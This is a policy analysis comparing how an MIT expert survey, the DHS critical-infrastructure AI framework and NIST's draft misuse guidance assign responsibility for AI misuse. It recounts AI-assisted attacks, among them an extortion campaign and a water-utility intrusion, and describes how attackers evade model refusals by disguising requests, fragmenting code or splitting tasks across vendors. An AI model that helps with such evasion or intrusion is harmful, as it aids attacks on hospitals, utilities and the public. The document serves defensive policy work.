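One expert rated users as minimally responsible for weapons and cyberattacks because they do not control how a system is built or repaired. That is reasonable for an office worker using a chatbot, but the criminal who ran the Claude Code extortion was also an AI user, and the expert is unlikely to have meant that kind of user.

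### Whether regulators are responsible in the same sense

The panel gave governance actors some of its highest responsibility ratings. One panellist, writing about fraud and scams, kept them at "minimally responsible" and called the majority's view a category error. The panellist argued that judges are not responsible for the crimes they try, and that any responsibility they do have differs in kind from that of a criminal or a maker of lock picks. A regulator's job, in this view, is to require somebody else to address the risk. If that made the regulator responsible for the risk itself, another regulator would be needed to hold the first one responsible, and so on without end.

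Other panellists thought governance actors were responsible because of the same power the sceptic described. One raised the rating for governance actors on unequal performance across groups, arguing that only they can set binding standards, require testing and enforce accountability, and that weak rules allow harmful systems onto the market. Another, writing about AI systems that pursue their own goals, said only governance actors could efficiently calm a race between developers, particularly across borders.

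The survey's wording supports the majority's view, because it defined responsibility to include leading efforts against a risk, as a legislature does when it orders safety tests. The concern about an endless chain of regulators is also weaker than it looks, because courts, legislatures and voters already hold regulators to account without a special body.

The sceptic is right, however, that a regulator scored 5 would need to respond with a rule, an inspection or a fine, whereas a developer scored 5 would need to change the model. The category also groups standards bodies, which may only write guidelines, with governments that can close a company down. A high score for the group therefore does not show which members have the power to act.

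### Deployers first or developers first

The strongest dissent on weapons and cyberattacks came from the panellist who ranked deployers above general-purpose developers, arguing that deployers hold the access keys, run the networks and respond to incidents. In this panellist's view, general-purpose developers and infrastructure providers still have substantial but narrower duties. They should supply components that nobody has tampered with, keep customers' systems separate and manage encryption keys safely. The panellist assigned no responsibility to affected stakeholders.

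Comments on other risks support this reasoning. One panellist argued that the security flaws in AI products lie in the system around the model, and that nobody expects a system to secure itself. A second, with experience at a deployer, listed the privacy decisions that deployers make: which model to buy and on what terms, what to record, how long to keep it, and who may see it. The model's developer often knows little about what the deployer has promised its customers. A third panellist, writing about overreliance, warned that firms that buy or license models "can and will ignore even effective mitigations", in which case developers cannot do the deployers' work for them.

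Most panellists preferred to act before a model reaches its many customers, because developers choose the design and default settings that affect everything built on it. One panellist, quoted in the MIT AI Risk Repository's summary, compared developers to social media platforms, which the panellist called "the best point of intervention" even though individuals are responsible for the misinformation they share.

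The two approaches work better together, as a hypothetical example shows. If criminals used one model to try to attack 1,000 hospitals, and each hospital had a 90% chance of stopping the attack, about 100 attacks would succeed. If the hospitals had no defences but a safeguard in the model blocked 90% of the attempts, about 100 would also succeed. With both layers, about ten would succeed if the two failed independently. The true figure would probably be higher, because criminals who can get around the model's safeguard are likely to be more skilled at breaking into hospitals too.

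The dispute is partly about where one role ends and the next begins. A social media platform is more like a deployer than a developer because it runs a service and can monitor what happens on it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are both developers and deployers, and one panellist thought they could do more about AI-generated misinformation as deployers, for instance by limiting who has access, than by changing how they build models. When Anthropic disrupted the extortion operation, it was acting on a service it ran. Some of the responsibility that the panel gave to developers may therefore belong to the same companies in their role as deployers.

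This matters most for open-weight models. Saeri and colleagues list four upstream safeguards: training the model to behave as intended, protecting its parameters from theft, filtering what users type, and screening what the model produces. Only the training can still help once a criminal has downloaded the model, because the parameters are already public and whoever runs the model controls the input and output filters.

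A weakness of the deployer-first ranking is that it can give organisations with the same defences different positions. A hospital that uses no AI still has access keys, networks and people who respond to incidents, but the survey would class it as an affected stakeholder, a group the dissenting expert considered not responsible. If the hospital bought an AI tool for reading X-rays, it would become a deployer and move to the top of the ranking, although its defences against an outside attacker might be the same. The expert's criterion applies to organisations that defend computer systems, and the survey has no category for them.

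The ranking also suits cyberattacks better than biological weapons, where there may be no network to defend. However, the same expert did put specialised developers of biological and chemical tools alongside deployers. Another panellist argued that developers of specialised biology models are uniquely able to reduce the dangers and study safety in their field.

Deciding which company controls what can be difficult in practice. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins and Klyman, 2025) describes how AI products often come out of networks of outsourced models, data and tools. These networks lack the modularity and spare parts that help people in other supply chains find, isolate and correct a failure. The deployer of a product may not know which component failed, and developers may not know where their models ended up.

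Saeri and colleagues would leave primary responsibility with general-purpose developers and governance actors, and have the other roles add layers of defence. They also warn of an "accountability sink", in which so many organisations share a duty that none of them carries it out. Their ratings cannot show whether sharing responsibility will add protection or create such a sink. That depends on whether each organisation has a specific job, such as monitoring accounts or keeping backups, and whether somebody checks that the job gets done.

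### What the seven roles leave out

The most obvious omission from the seven categories is the attacker. A lone criminal fits the definition of a user, but a state is harder to place because the same government can be a governance actor when it passes a law on AI and a threat actor when it uses AI to attack another country's power grid. Giving governance actors a high responsibility score assumes that they want to reduce the risk, which is not always true of states.

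Leaving attackers out of the seven categories makes it harder to judge the other roles. A safeguard that stops an amateur may do little against an intelligence agency with its own models, so the developer's ability to prevent harm depends on who is attacking. The panellists had to imagine an attacker, and they may have imagined very different ones. There may still have been a good reason to leave attackers out, since they will not volunteer to address the risk.

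The definition of vulnerability leaves out coping capacity, but one panellist considered it anyway. This expert argued that every role must be vulnerable because AI-assisted attacks had already succeeded against all of them. The expert also predicted that organisations able to expand their defences as quickly as attackers improve would have some chance, but the average person would have none. An expert could also include recovery under sensitivity, reasoning that a hospital with good backups suffers less.

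The survey counts skills and resources under responsibility, as part of an actor's capability to address the risk. A hospital that hires a security team and practises working without computers could therefore receive a higher responsibility score. Its vulnerability score need not fall, even though the hospital is now much safer.

Finally, Saeri and colleagues say that their survey, in asking about responsibility, did not separate who *could* act, who *should* act, and who would be *pivotal*, meaning that their action would change the outcome. Suppose three companies offer models that are equally good at writing malware. Each company could block a criminal, and each arguably should, but none is pivotal alone because the criminal can switch to another. They change the outcome only if all three act. If only one model is good enough, its developer is pivotal alone. An expert might give each developer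 a 5 in both cases, although the first calls for a common standard and the second for close attention to one company.

Peter Slattery, a co-author of the study, told the MIT Sloan School of Management that a key aim was to work out "who needs to do what differently" and how they should coordinate. The ratings partly show who needs to act, but they cannot show what those actors should do differently. The example of the three companies shows that coordination depends on a question the survey did not ask separately.

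### How the consensus rule affects the results

Saeri and colleagues report that the panel agreed most about extreme ratings. It reached consensus on 81% of the pairings of a role with a risk that had a median vulnerability of 5 ("extremely vulnerable"), but on only 14% of those with a median of 3 ("moderately vulnerable"). The researchers conclude that experts agree on who is highly vulnerable and differ over the middle of the scale. Some of this pattern could come from how the study defined consensus.

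The paper describes the rule in three ways. The methods section requires at least 90% of answers to be within one point of the median and more than 60% to be exactly on it. The supplement has the same 90% condition but requires only that more than 50% of answers be exactly on the median. The chart notes mention only the 90% condition.

The condition on how many experts chose the median answer is much easier to meet when the median is at the end of the scale. Because 5 is the highest possible answer, the median can be 5 only if more than half the experts chose 5, so such a cell automatically passes the supplement's 50% condition. At most 84 experts rated the roles for weapons and cyberattacks. If all 84 rated a role, a median of 5 would require at least 43 answers of 5, and the 60% condition would require 51. A median of 3 doesn't require any answers of 3, since 42 answers of 2 and 42 answers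 of 4 would produce it.

The following examples use invented answers from 100 experts.

| Answers | Median | Within one point | On the median | Chart notes | Supplement | Methods section |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 chose 2, 40 chose 3, 30 chose 4 | 3 | 100% | 40% | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 30 chose 4, 70 chose 5 | 5 | 100% | 70% | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 8 chose 3, 40 chose 4, 52 chose 5 | 5 | 92% | 52% | Pass | Pass | Fail |
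| 15 chose 1, 20 chose 2, 30 chose 3, 20 chose 4, 15 chose 5 | 3 | 70% | 30% | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The top two rows could come from groups that disagree by the same amount. If everyone in the group split 30/40/30 around 3 moved their opinion up by two points, 30 experts would want to answer 4, 40 would want to answer 5, and 30 would want to answer 6. The scale stops at 5, so 70 experts would choose 5 and the cell would reach consensus. The original group, with the same spread of opinion, fails two of the three versions of the rule.

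For a rough estimate of how large the effect could be, suppose opinions follow a bell curve centred exactly on the median rating and experts round to the nearest whole number. Under the rule in the methods section, a cell centred on 3 reaches consensus only if the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is below about 0.6 points. The limit for a cell centred on 5 is nearly 1.2, so the rule allows about twice as much disagreement there. Under the rule in the chart notes, the limits are much closer, at about 0.9 and 1.2. A cell rated 5 can also lose its advantage if opinions centre on, say, 4.6, which is only just high enough to give a median of 5.

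The meaning of the 14% therefore depends on which rule the researchers applied. With the 60% condition, a moderate cell could fail even if every expert was within a point of the median, so the rule might explain much of the gap. With the 90% condition alone, a moderate cell could fail only if more than a tenth of the experts chose 1 or 5, so 86% of the moderate cells would have had substantial disagreement.

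MIT's *Responsibility*, a web page from the project, uses checkmarks to show areas of consensus but does not state the threshold. On its companion page about vulnerability, MIT says that longer bars mean stronger agreement, but the bars in the paper show median ratings, so a reader could mistake a high rating for a unanimous one. Counting how many experts chose each rating in each cell, then applying the three versions of the consensus rule, would show how much of the pattern holds under each.

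The end of the scale does not easily explain every case of agreement. Infrastructure providers received a median vulnerability rating of 2 for most risks, with consensus. That agreement looks genuine, because a median of 2 does not force answers to gather on one number as a median of 5 does. The researchers' claim that cells meeting their threshold reflect real agreement is also reasonable, but experts were not necessarily much more divided in every cell that fell below it.

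### Facts, values and definitions

Saeri and colleagues think the panel's disagreements about vulnerability are largely factual, since better evidence could in principle show who is exposed to which risk. They consider disagreements about responsibility to be largely about values. Their example is whether infrastructure providers should be held responsible for harm caused by many AI agents interacting. They do not expect more data to settle this, because the answer depends on how much weight to give immediate and remote causes and on where in the supply chain liability should fall.

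The expert who said that users are harmed by security attacks but not exposed to them was disputing the meaning of "exposed", not any fact about the attacks. A clearer definition would resolve more of this disagreement than new evidence could. The same is true of the loan applicant, because experts could agree about the harm and still place the applicant in different roles.

Much of the question of responsibility is factual, because evidence bears on two of its three components, capability and causal influence. For example, a panellist argued that nobody can trace an instance of discrimination back to a particular choice of training data. That is a technical claim that could turn out to be false, as is the claim that companies can limit misinformation more easily as deployers than as developers.

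The researchers suggest that adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree design a study together, might resolve some of the disputes their survey left open. Such a study could measure how often a cloud provider would spot an attacker among its customers and how many innocent customers it would suspect. The results would not show how much of those customers' privacy is worth giving up to catch the attacker.

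## The US Homeland Security framework for critical infrastructure

In the MIT survey's scheme, a hospital changes role when it buys an AI tool for reading X-rays, even if its defences against outside attackers stay the same. The *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*, published by the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) in November 2024, avoids this problem by putting organisations that run essential services in their own category. It is a voluntary guide to using AI safely in 16 sectors, including energy, water, health care and finance.

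### Five groups and three kinds of vulnerability

The framework divides responsibility among cloud and compute infrastructure providers, AI developers, critical infrastructure owners and operators, civil society, and the public sector. Civil society means organisations outside industry and government, such as nonprofits, labour unions and universities, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The public sector includes government agencies and other government-controlled bodies, so a town-owned water utility is both an operator and part of the public sector.

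"AI developer" has a broader meaning here than in the MIT survey. Baker McKenzie, another law firm, quotes the definition as entities that "develop, train, and/or enable access to AI models or applications". A cloud company that offers other firms' models on its platform is therefore both a developer and an infrastructure provider. This addresses one MIT panellist's point that cloud platforms decide which models their customers can choose. But the definition also groups the company that trained a model with a small firm that built a scheduling app on top of it, though the two have very different power to prevent misuse.

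DHS worked with its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to identify three kinds of vulnerability: attacks using AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures of design and implementation. At a water utility, for example, a criminal could use a coding agent to break into the network, an intruder could tamper with the model that predicts leaks, or a badly tested system could add too much chlorine without anyone intending harm. DHS uses "vulnerability" loosely, since disaster researchers would call an attack a hazard.

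DHS also ranked risks by scale, from those affecting a single facility to those affecting one sector, several connected sectors or the whole nation. AI that significantly helps someone make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon ranks at the top, while an attack that cut off one town's water would probably rank at the bottom.

### What each group should do

The framework sorts duties under five headings. This table covers the three groups in the AI supply chain, based on summaries by the law firms Baker McKenzie and Alston & Bird.

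| Heading | Shared by all three | Cloud and compute providers | AI developers | Operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure environments | Protect systems from intruders | Vet suppliers, guard data centres | Control access to models | No extra duty |
| Responsible design | None | Report security flaws | Build in security, test for dangerous capabilities, align models with human values | Buy AI responsibly, assess each use, keep human oversight |
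| Data governance | Protect data | Keep data available | Check the quality of data and outputs | Manage what they collect |
| Safe deployment | None | Test systems | Match access to risk, identify AI-generated content | Keep up basic security, train staff, tell the public how they use AI |
| Monitoring | Watch how systems behave | Set up ways to report harmful activity | Support independent assessments | Keep backup systems, share performance data |

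All three groups should also prepare for incidents, although the framework puts this under different headings for different groups.

Similar duties can involve quite different work. A cloud company monitors its machines for unusual activity, and a developer monitors its models for hostile use. An operator mostly monitors whether the AI it has bought works properly, and this monitoring would not reveal an intruder using someone else's AI.

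The framework assigns testing for dangerous capabilities only to developers. Alston & Bird describes this testing as a strategy for identifying a model's abilities in cybersecurity, the physical and life sciences, and autonomous activity. It is the duty most relevant to biological weapons, since a water company or a bank can do little about those.

Under the framework, civil society should help write standards, do research and educate policymakers. It should also consider infrastructure when developing standards for red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. Governments should set rules, fund safety research, develop oversight and provide emergency services.

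### An attack on a water utility

In January 2026 an unknown attacker broke into the office network of a water and drainage utility serving Monterrey, Mexico. *AI in the Breach*, an analysis by the industrial security company Dragos, reports that the attacker used Anthropic's Claude for most of the technical work and OpenAI's GPT models to process the collected data. Claude identified a server that could provide access to the utility's control equipment, although the attacker had shown no earlier interest in it. Attempts to log in to the server failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the controls.

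The US framework does not apply in Mexico, so suppose the same attack hit a town-owned utility in the United States. Under the framework, the two developers should have tested their models' hacking ability before release, restricted access accordingly, and monitored for abuse afterwards. But the attacker split the work between the two companies, so neither could see all of it. One company's model wrote attack tools, while the other's sorted data and wrote reports in Spanish, which can look like ordinary office work. The law firms' summaries include a duty for developers to communicate risks, but not a specific duty to warn each other about a suspicious customer.

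A cloud company should have watched for unusual activity and agreed with its customers on how to report harm. But if it hosted one of the models, its customer was the AI developer, and the attack was a tiny part of that developer's traffic. If the attacker rented servers directly, the attacker was the customer and would not have reported the harm. Some proposals would go further and have cloud companies check who their customers are.

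The utility should have secured its network, trained its staff and planned for an attack. These measures would have helped a good deal, because Dragos found that the attacker used well-known techniques and that the AI mainly saved time and effort. Claude identified the route towards the control equipment within hours of entering the office network. Dragos recommends that utilities also monitor their control networks, since preventive measures sometimes fail and defenders now have less time to react.

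The framework's main gap is that nobody has a clear duty to warn the victim. If Anthropic noticed the attack and closed the account, the intruder might still have working passwords and could continue with other tools without the utility knowing. Under the framework, developers should inform their customers about risks, but a utility that has never bought AI is not a customer. According to Alston & Bird, cloud companies should use existing reporting channels where appropriate, including the information-sharing centres that pass warnings around a sector. A similar duty for developers, with a deadline, would close much of the gap.

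It would not help against an attacker who ran an open-weight model on their own machines. The utility would then have to rely on its own defences.

### Operators as deployers and as victims

DHS classifies operators by the service they provide, whether or not they use AI. The hospital in the earlier example is an operator before and after it buys the X-ray tool, so its basic security duties do not depend on the purchase. This is an improvement on the MIT roles for anyone assessing cyberattacks.

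The category also reflects the fact that operators know things a developer cannot learn by testing a model, such as whether a particular town has only one working pump or how long a hospital can manage without its laboratory. According to Government Technology's *DHS Issues Guidance on Adopting AI in Critical Infrastructure*, operators' reports on how AI performs in practice are meant to inform developers about its effects in such settings.

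The duty to keep backup systems is another advantage because it covers part of coping capacity, which the MIT survey left out. In July 2026, hackers disrupted controls at water towers and treatment plants in more than 30 Minnesota communities (University of Minnesota Water Resources Center, *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems*, 2026). Utilities kept the water safe by running equipment by hand, according to Wastewater Digest's *Federal agencies warn of active cyber threat to Siemens PLCs*. Whether the attackers used AI is unclear, but manual operation would have helped either way.

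Most of the operators' duties, however, apply to organisations that have bought AI. Of the 16 duties Baker McKenzie lists, only about five would help much against an attacker who brings their own AI: securing existing systems, basic security, staff training, incident planning and backup systems. The rest include procurement, human oversight and testing the operator's own AI.

The water sector's information-sharing centre, WaterISAC, presented the framework in the same way. In *DHS Unveils Framework for the Safe and Secure Deployment of AI*, Zupan (2024) encouraged members who were using or considering AI to read the document. A utility doing neither could reasonably have ignored it, although an attacker could still use AI against that utility.

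The framework has no separate group for the people who drink a treatment plant's water. Civil society and the public sector are supposed to protect and speak for them. That makes sense in a list of duties, since a household can do almost nothing about an attack on the plant. It also means that readers cannot use the framework to identify who would suffer most if an operator failed.

The category of operators may also expand to include AI companies. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a report that urged the government to treat the AI industry itself as critical infrastructure. This would recognise that attackers also target models and data centres, and would put companies such as OpenAI in the same category as rural water districts.

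### Large and small operators

The operator category includes organisations with very different resources. An airline or a national bank can pass the framework to a security department, but rural water systems usually have no security experts on staff, and they have old, insecure equipment and severe funding shortages (Geller, 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help*).

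CISA counted more than 100 internet-exposed water systems that attackers targeted in July 2026, in at least 12 states. Many had industrial controllers connected directly to a cellular modem. CISA said none of the attacks had caused significant disruption, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). In a separate warning, CISA and four other federal agencies said attackers were using AI-assisted scripts to find exposed controllers, Wastewater Digest reported.

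A small utility in this position should probably start by taking its controllers off the public internet, but that step is harder to find in a list of 16 duties that includes tasks such as measuring the impact of AI. The same summary lists only ten duties for cloud companies, so a town water department has a longer list than Amazon's cloud business. That is odd, even though the number of duties is a crude measure of the work involved.

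In the MIT survey's terms, the DHS framework gives every operator much the same obligation, but the smallest operators may lack the capability to meet it. If a small utility fails to monitor its network, it may have had nobody to do the monitoring, so an assessor should not assume that it was careless.

The EPA, the US environmental regulator, announced $11.75 million for ten projects to protect drinking water from cyberattacks and extreme weather. The grants came from a programme for midsize and large systems, so the smallest utilities, which have the fewest staff, were not eligible.

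*The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (Franklin Kramer, Robert Butler and Melanie Teplinsky, 2026) proposes stronger defences for large utilities and hands-on help for small ones. The Water Watch Center already provides some of that help. The National Rural Water Association and DEF CON Franklin, a group of volunteer hackers, launched it in August 2026. It pays security firms to detect intrusions and advise rural utilities, and by November it was working in 26 states, Geller reported.

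This arrangement does not fit the framework's five groups very well. The center resembles civil society, but it defends networks, whereas civil society's role in the framework is research, standards and education. The security firms the center hires do not clearly belong to any group, although they may be the only people watching a small utility's network.

According to *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026), the attacks have also increased support for minimum security standards and more funding. The two need to go together because a small utility would know from a standard what to do first, but could not do it without money or outside help.

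### Who wrote the framework and what became of it

DHS developed the framework with its Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, which it created under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. SecurityInfoWatch's *New DHS Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024) lists the board's 22 founding members. Ten ran technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet, Nvidia and Amazon Web Services. Three others ran Delta Air Lines, Occidental Petroleum and the defence company Northrop Grumman. The rest were public officials, academics and leaders of civil society groups.

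No board member came from a hospital, a school or a rural utility. The closest was the mayor of Seattle, a large city that runs its own water system. This may help explain why the framework does not distinguish between large and small operators, although no public record of the board's discussions shows whether it did.

AI companies had useful knowledge to contribute, but they were also helping to write their own duties. Alejandro Mayorkas, then the homeland security secretary, said wide adoption of the framework might help delay or prevent premature regulation that could "suffocate our inventiveness", Government Technology reported. According to Morrison Foerster, the framework recommends that developers identify AI-generated content where this is technically feasible and "commercially reasonable". This wording lets a company decide that the cost is too high.

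The framework recommended that developers test for dangerous capabilities and support independent assessments, which cost money and can produce embarrassing results. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, singled out the testing and security provisions for praise, according to Biometric Update's *DHS releases framework for the use of AI in critical infrastructure*. Because the framework was voluntary, it gave companies that didn't want to pay for this work little new incentive to do so.

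Mayorkas planned to spread the framework without legal force, relying on board members to follow it in their own organisations and persuade others to do the same. But on 20 January 2025, the day President Trump took office, DHS ended all memberships of its advisory committees, including the board's. Trump revoked Biden's executive order the same day. In a letter, one member of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025) called the dismissals "brash and shortsighted" and urged DHS to reinstate the members or appoint qualified replacements.

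DHS instead abolished the board, effective 7 March, as it announced in its *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025). The same notice ended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, where government and operators had discussed security.

The framework seems to remain in place, at least on paper, despite the board's abolition. The notice that abolished the board did not mention the framework, which CISA's *Partner AI Publications* page has listed among the department's publications. DHS does not appear to have formally withdrawn or revised it by late 2026. DHS had intended the framework to change with the industry, according to Zupan, but the board that helped write it can no longer update it.

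The Trump administration has since taken other approaches. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary framework for the most advanced models, according to Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026). In November, the White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026) described a coordinated government-wide effort, including work to modernise federal systems.

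CISA, which helped identify the framework's three kinds of vulnerability, has had a smaller public role in AI policy. It was rebuilding after staff cuts in October 2026 (DiMolfetta, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*, 2026). Its new strategic plan mentioned AI only briefly (Geller, *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan*, 2026). The agency was also missing from public discussions of the White House's AI task force. Experts told Geller that without CISA, the task force could struggle to work with the companies and utilities that run essential services (*As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026).

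## NIST's draft guidance on misuse of foundation models

The DHS framework covers accidents and design failures as well as attacks. In the same period, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the US Commerce Department that develops technical standards, was drafting guidance on misuse alone. Its U.S. AI Safety Institute, set up to study advanced models, published a first draft of the guidance, NIST AI 800-1, in July 2024 and a longer second draft in January 2025. The guidance is voluntary, and NIST does not appear to have finalised it.

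Both drafts cover "dual-use foundation models", a term from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Such a model is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters, and performs very well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. It still counts if its developer has added safeguards. Misuse includes help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and sexual images of children or of adults who have not consented. The guidance excludes smaller specialised models, although the institute acknowledges that people can misuse many of them too.

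### From the initial developer to the supply chain

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's first draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), focused on the initial developer, the company that first creates the model. The institute reasoned that initial developers do most to determine a model's capabilities, its safeguards and who can access it. Under the draft, a partner that leads a model's release, such as a cloud company, would share the responsibility. Deployers, auditors, civil society and governments also had important roles but were "not the focus of this document".

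The first draft left a gap for misuse after release. For example, a volunteer might download an open-weight model, retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests, and post the new version on a hosting site, where a criminal finds it. The initial developer may never learn of this. The volunteer and the hosting site could each have prevented it, but the draft had no specific advice for either.

More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the draft, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group whose nearly 400 members include both providers and users of digital content, submitted a response (SIIA's *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024)). The AI Alliance, which promotes open AI development, also responded and later wrote that NIST had adopted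 many of its recommendations.

The second draft of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is still mainly for developers. But it includes a section on eight other groups, more advice for developers of open models, and appendices on chemical and biological misuse, cyber misuse, and measuring risk.

The institute also softened its guidance on risk thresholds. In the first draft, developers were to identify a level of misuse risk they considered unacceptable and set a threshold for each threat. In the second, they match safeguards to the capabilities they expect and consider the risk in light of their own "risk tolerances". A developer following the first draft would have written down a limit before knowing how well its model performed, and outsiders could have questioned any later change.

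### Eight groups and what each can control

The eight groups and their main tasks are as follows.

| Group | Main task | What the group can see or control |
|---|---|---|
| Compute providers | Protect model weights (the trained parameters) from theft | The machines that hold the model |
| Model hosting platforms | Set terms of service, monitor for misuse and report it | Which models and datasets people can find |
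| Model adapters, application developers and deployers | Build on the initial developer's risk information, add safeguards, choose suitable uses | The finished product and its setting |
| Distribution platforms, such as app stores | Set terms, add safeguards to models they run, monitor and report misuse | Which applications reach the public |
| Third-party evaluators and auditors | Test models, audit developers, help set standards | Evidence independent of the developer |
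| Academics and external researchers | Invent safeguards and better ways to measure risk | Research methods |
| Government agencies | Study sensitive risks in classified settings, enforce the law, strengthen society's defences | Secret information and legal powers |
| Users and the public | Report misuse and flaws in models | What they come across themselves |

Each group's tasks follow from what it can see or control, though the institute does not state a general rule for dividing them. It puts developers first for the same kind of reason. They have "the most insight" into a model's design and baseline capabilities, can act early, and control how the model first becomes available.

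This division fixes some of the problems with the MIT survey's roles. The survey put suppliers of data and computing power in one category, whereas NIST's draft groups sites that distribute datasets with sites that distribute models, because both can remove a listing. The draft also separates hosting platforms from compute providers, which makes it clearer who can act against the volunteer's retrained model. The hosting site can take the model down, though it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

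The draft guidance gives compute providers the narrow task of protecting the models that customers store with them. Their entry in the list does not mention checking who those customers are.

No group is on the draft's list because it is exposed to harm. The public, whom the MIT panel rated among the most vulnerable, comes last and is asked only to report. That is reasonable for patients but less suitable for a hospital, which can do a lot to stop an intruder. As in the MIT survey, a hospital counts as a deployer only if it has bought an AI tool. Otherwise it is classed with the public, so the DHS framework's category of operators is a better guide to what it should do.

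### The seven objectives and the cyber appendix

The second draft sets out seven objectives and 20 practices for achieving them. The cyber appendix explains how developers, deployers and outside evaluators can apply them to attacks on computer systems.

| Objective | What a developer should do | Application to cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify potential misuse risk | Predict abilities from similar models, describe likely threats, estimate likelihood and impact | Group attackers by motive and skill |
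| 2. Plan to manage misuse risk | Match safeguards to expected abilities and set aside time and staff | Allow for harmful requests that look legitimate |
| 3. Protect the model from unauthorised access (if necessary) | Guard against thieves and malicious employees | Ask whether security would hold against the expected attackers, including states |
| 4. Measure misuse risk | Test abilities and have experts attack the safeguards | Set the model to find security flaws or move through a simulated network |
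| 5. Mitigate misuse risk before deployments | Add safeguards, then limit or delay release if they are inadequate | Give verified defenders access first |
| 6. Monitor and respond to misuse | Detect abuse, plan a response, protect outside researchers | Look for suspicious patterns in an account over time |
| 7. Disclose risk management practices | Publish test results and report incidents | Explain the risk estimates so that defenders can challenge them |

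The appendix covers attackers in much more detail than the MIT survey, which had no category for them. A developer writes a "threat profile" that describes a type of attacker, the tasks the attacker must complete, how the model would help with each, and the resulting harm. For the Claude Code extortion, the attacker would be a criminal seeking money. The tasks would include scouting networks, harvesting login details and copying records, and the harm would be the ransom and the loss of private data.

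One capability may need several profiles. If a model can find security flaws, a criminal gang might use it to break into many poorly defended companies, while a state might use it to enter one well-defended network and stay there unseen. The gang can tolerate frequent failures if each attempt takes few resources, but the state needs a model that works reliably, because a single mistake on a closely monitored network could expose its operation.

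The institute recommends that developers compare their testers' skill, time and resources with the attacker's, and make the test easier if the testers fall short. Otherwise, a developer whose safeguard withstands three testers for a week might learn little about whether it would withstand an intelligence agency with hundreds of staff. The institute also recommends giving the model good instructions and the tools a human expert would use, such as a debugger, because attackers will do the same.

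Many evaluators test models with "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the model must break into a small system and find a hidden piece of text. Real software is larger and isn't designed to be solvable, so a high score does not show that a model can break into a bank's systems. A low score is more useful, because scoring below models already on the market is some evidence that a new model will not give attackers much new ability to find flaws.

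The draft says less about targets than about attackers. It mainly treats targets as defences that a model might meet, such as email filters, and as organisations whose losses a developer should count. It has no "target profile" to distinguish a hospital with tested backups from one without. But NIST does suggest looking for targets that skilled criminals can't yet attack profitably at scale but might with automation. Small water utilities could fit that description.

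The appendix acknowledges that attackers can get around safeguards that refuse harmful requests. They can present a phishing email as ordinary business outreach, or ask for pieces of code that are harmful only in combination. Monitoring accounts over longer periods may reveal the pattern, although a security researcher's account may look much the same. Monitoring would also have been less effective against the Monterrey attacker, who divided the work between two companies' models.

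The draft is more specific about reporting misuse than the law firms' summaries of the DHS framework. It recommends that developers share verified reports of misuse with other developers and AI incident databases, and work with police to track cases. If Anthropic had passed on what it knew about the Monterrey attacker, OpenAI could have checked its own accounts. But like the DHS framework, the draft gives nobody a clear duty to warn the victim.

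### Marginal risk

The guidance applies only to marginal risk, so a developer should compare its model with what attackers can already use, including older models and ordinary hacking software.

The cyber appendix includes a short calculation. Suppose a model automates a task that takes up 20% of the time needed for an attack. Each attack now takes 80% as long, so in the same period an attacker can attempt 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as many. If losses rise in proportion,

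marginal risk = (1.25 × baseline) − baseline = 0.25 × baseline

If this kind of attack already costs its victims $100 million a year, the model adds $25 million. The added losses grow quickly as the model automates more of the work. Automating half would double the number of attacks and add $100 million, and automating 80% would add $400 million.

The institute calls this effect "automation" and describes two others. "Attainment" means that more of the attempts succeed, and "accessibility" means that more people can make them. The effects multiply, so if a model allowed 25% more attempts per attacker, raised the success rate by 10% and brought in 20% more attackers, losses would rise by a factor of 1.25 × 1.1 × 1.2 = 1.65. The added risk would be $65 million, compared with $55 million if the three percentages were simply added.

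The institute notes that extra attacks may do less damage because attackers have already hit the easiest targets, or more because low costs attract new criminals. For rare disasters, it suggests multiplying the impact by the *increase* in likelihood. If a model raised the yearly chance of a $100 billion attack from 1% to 1.5%, its marginal risk would be $500 million a year.

Marginal risk is a sensible test of whether withholding one model would help, because withholding it achieves little if a free model already automates the same task equally well. But the test can miss harm that builds up over many releases. If five companies release models in turn, and each release makes attacks 25% more frequent than they were before it, every company can truthfully report a modest increase even though attacks have roughly tripled (1.25⁵ ≈ 3.05). The appendix's method has no step for combining these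 increases. That would require a fixed baseline, which a government agency is better placed to keep than a company assessing its own product.

### Models as one element of misuse risk

The institute argues that misuse risk depends on more than a model's capabilities. An attacker usually has to complete a chain of tasks, and a model helps with only some of them. The others may require equipment, materials or a way to deliver a weapon. Attackers may also have better tools than the model, and existing protections, such as controls on dangerous materials, may have more effect on whether anyone is harmed.

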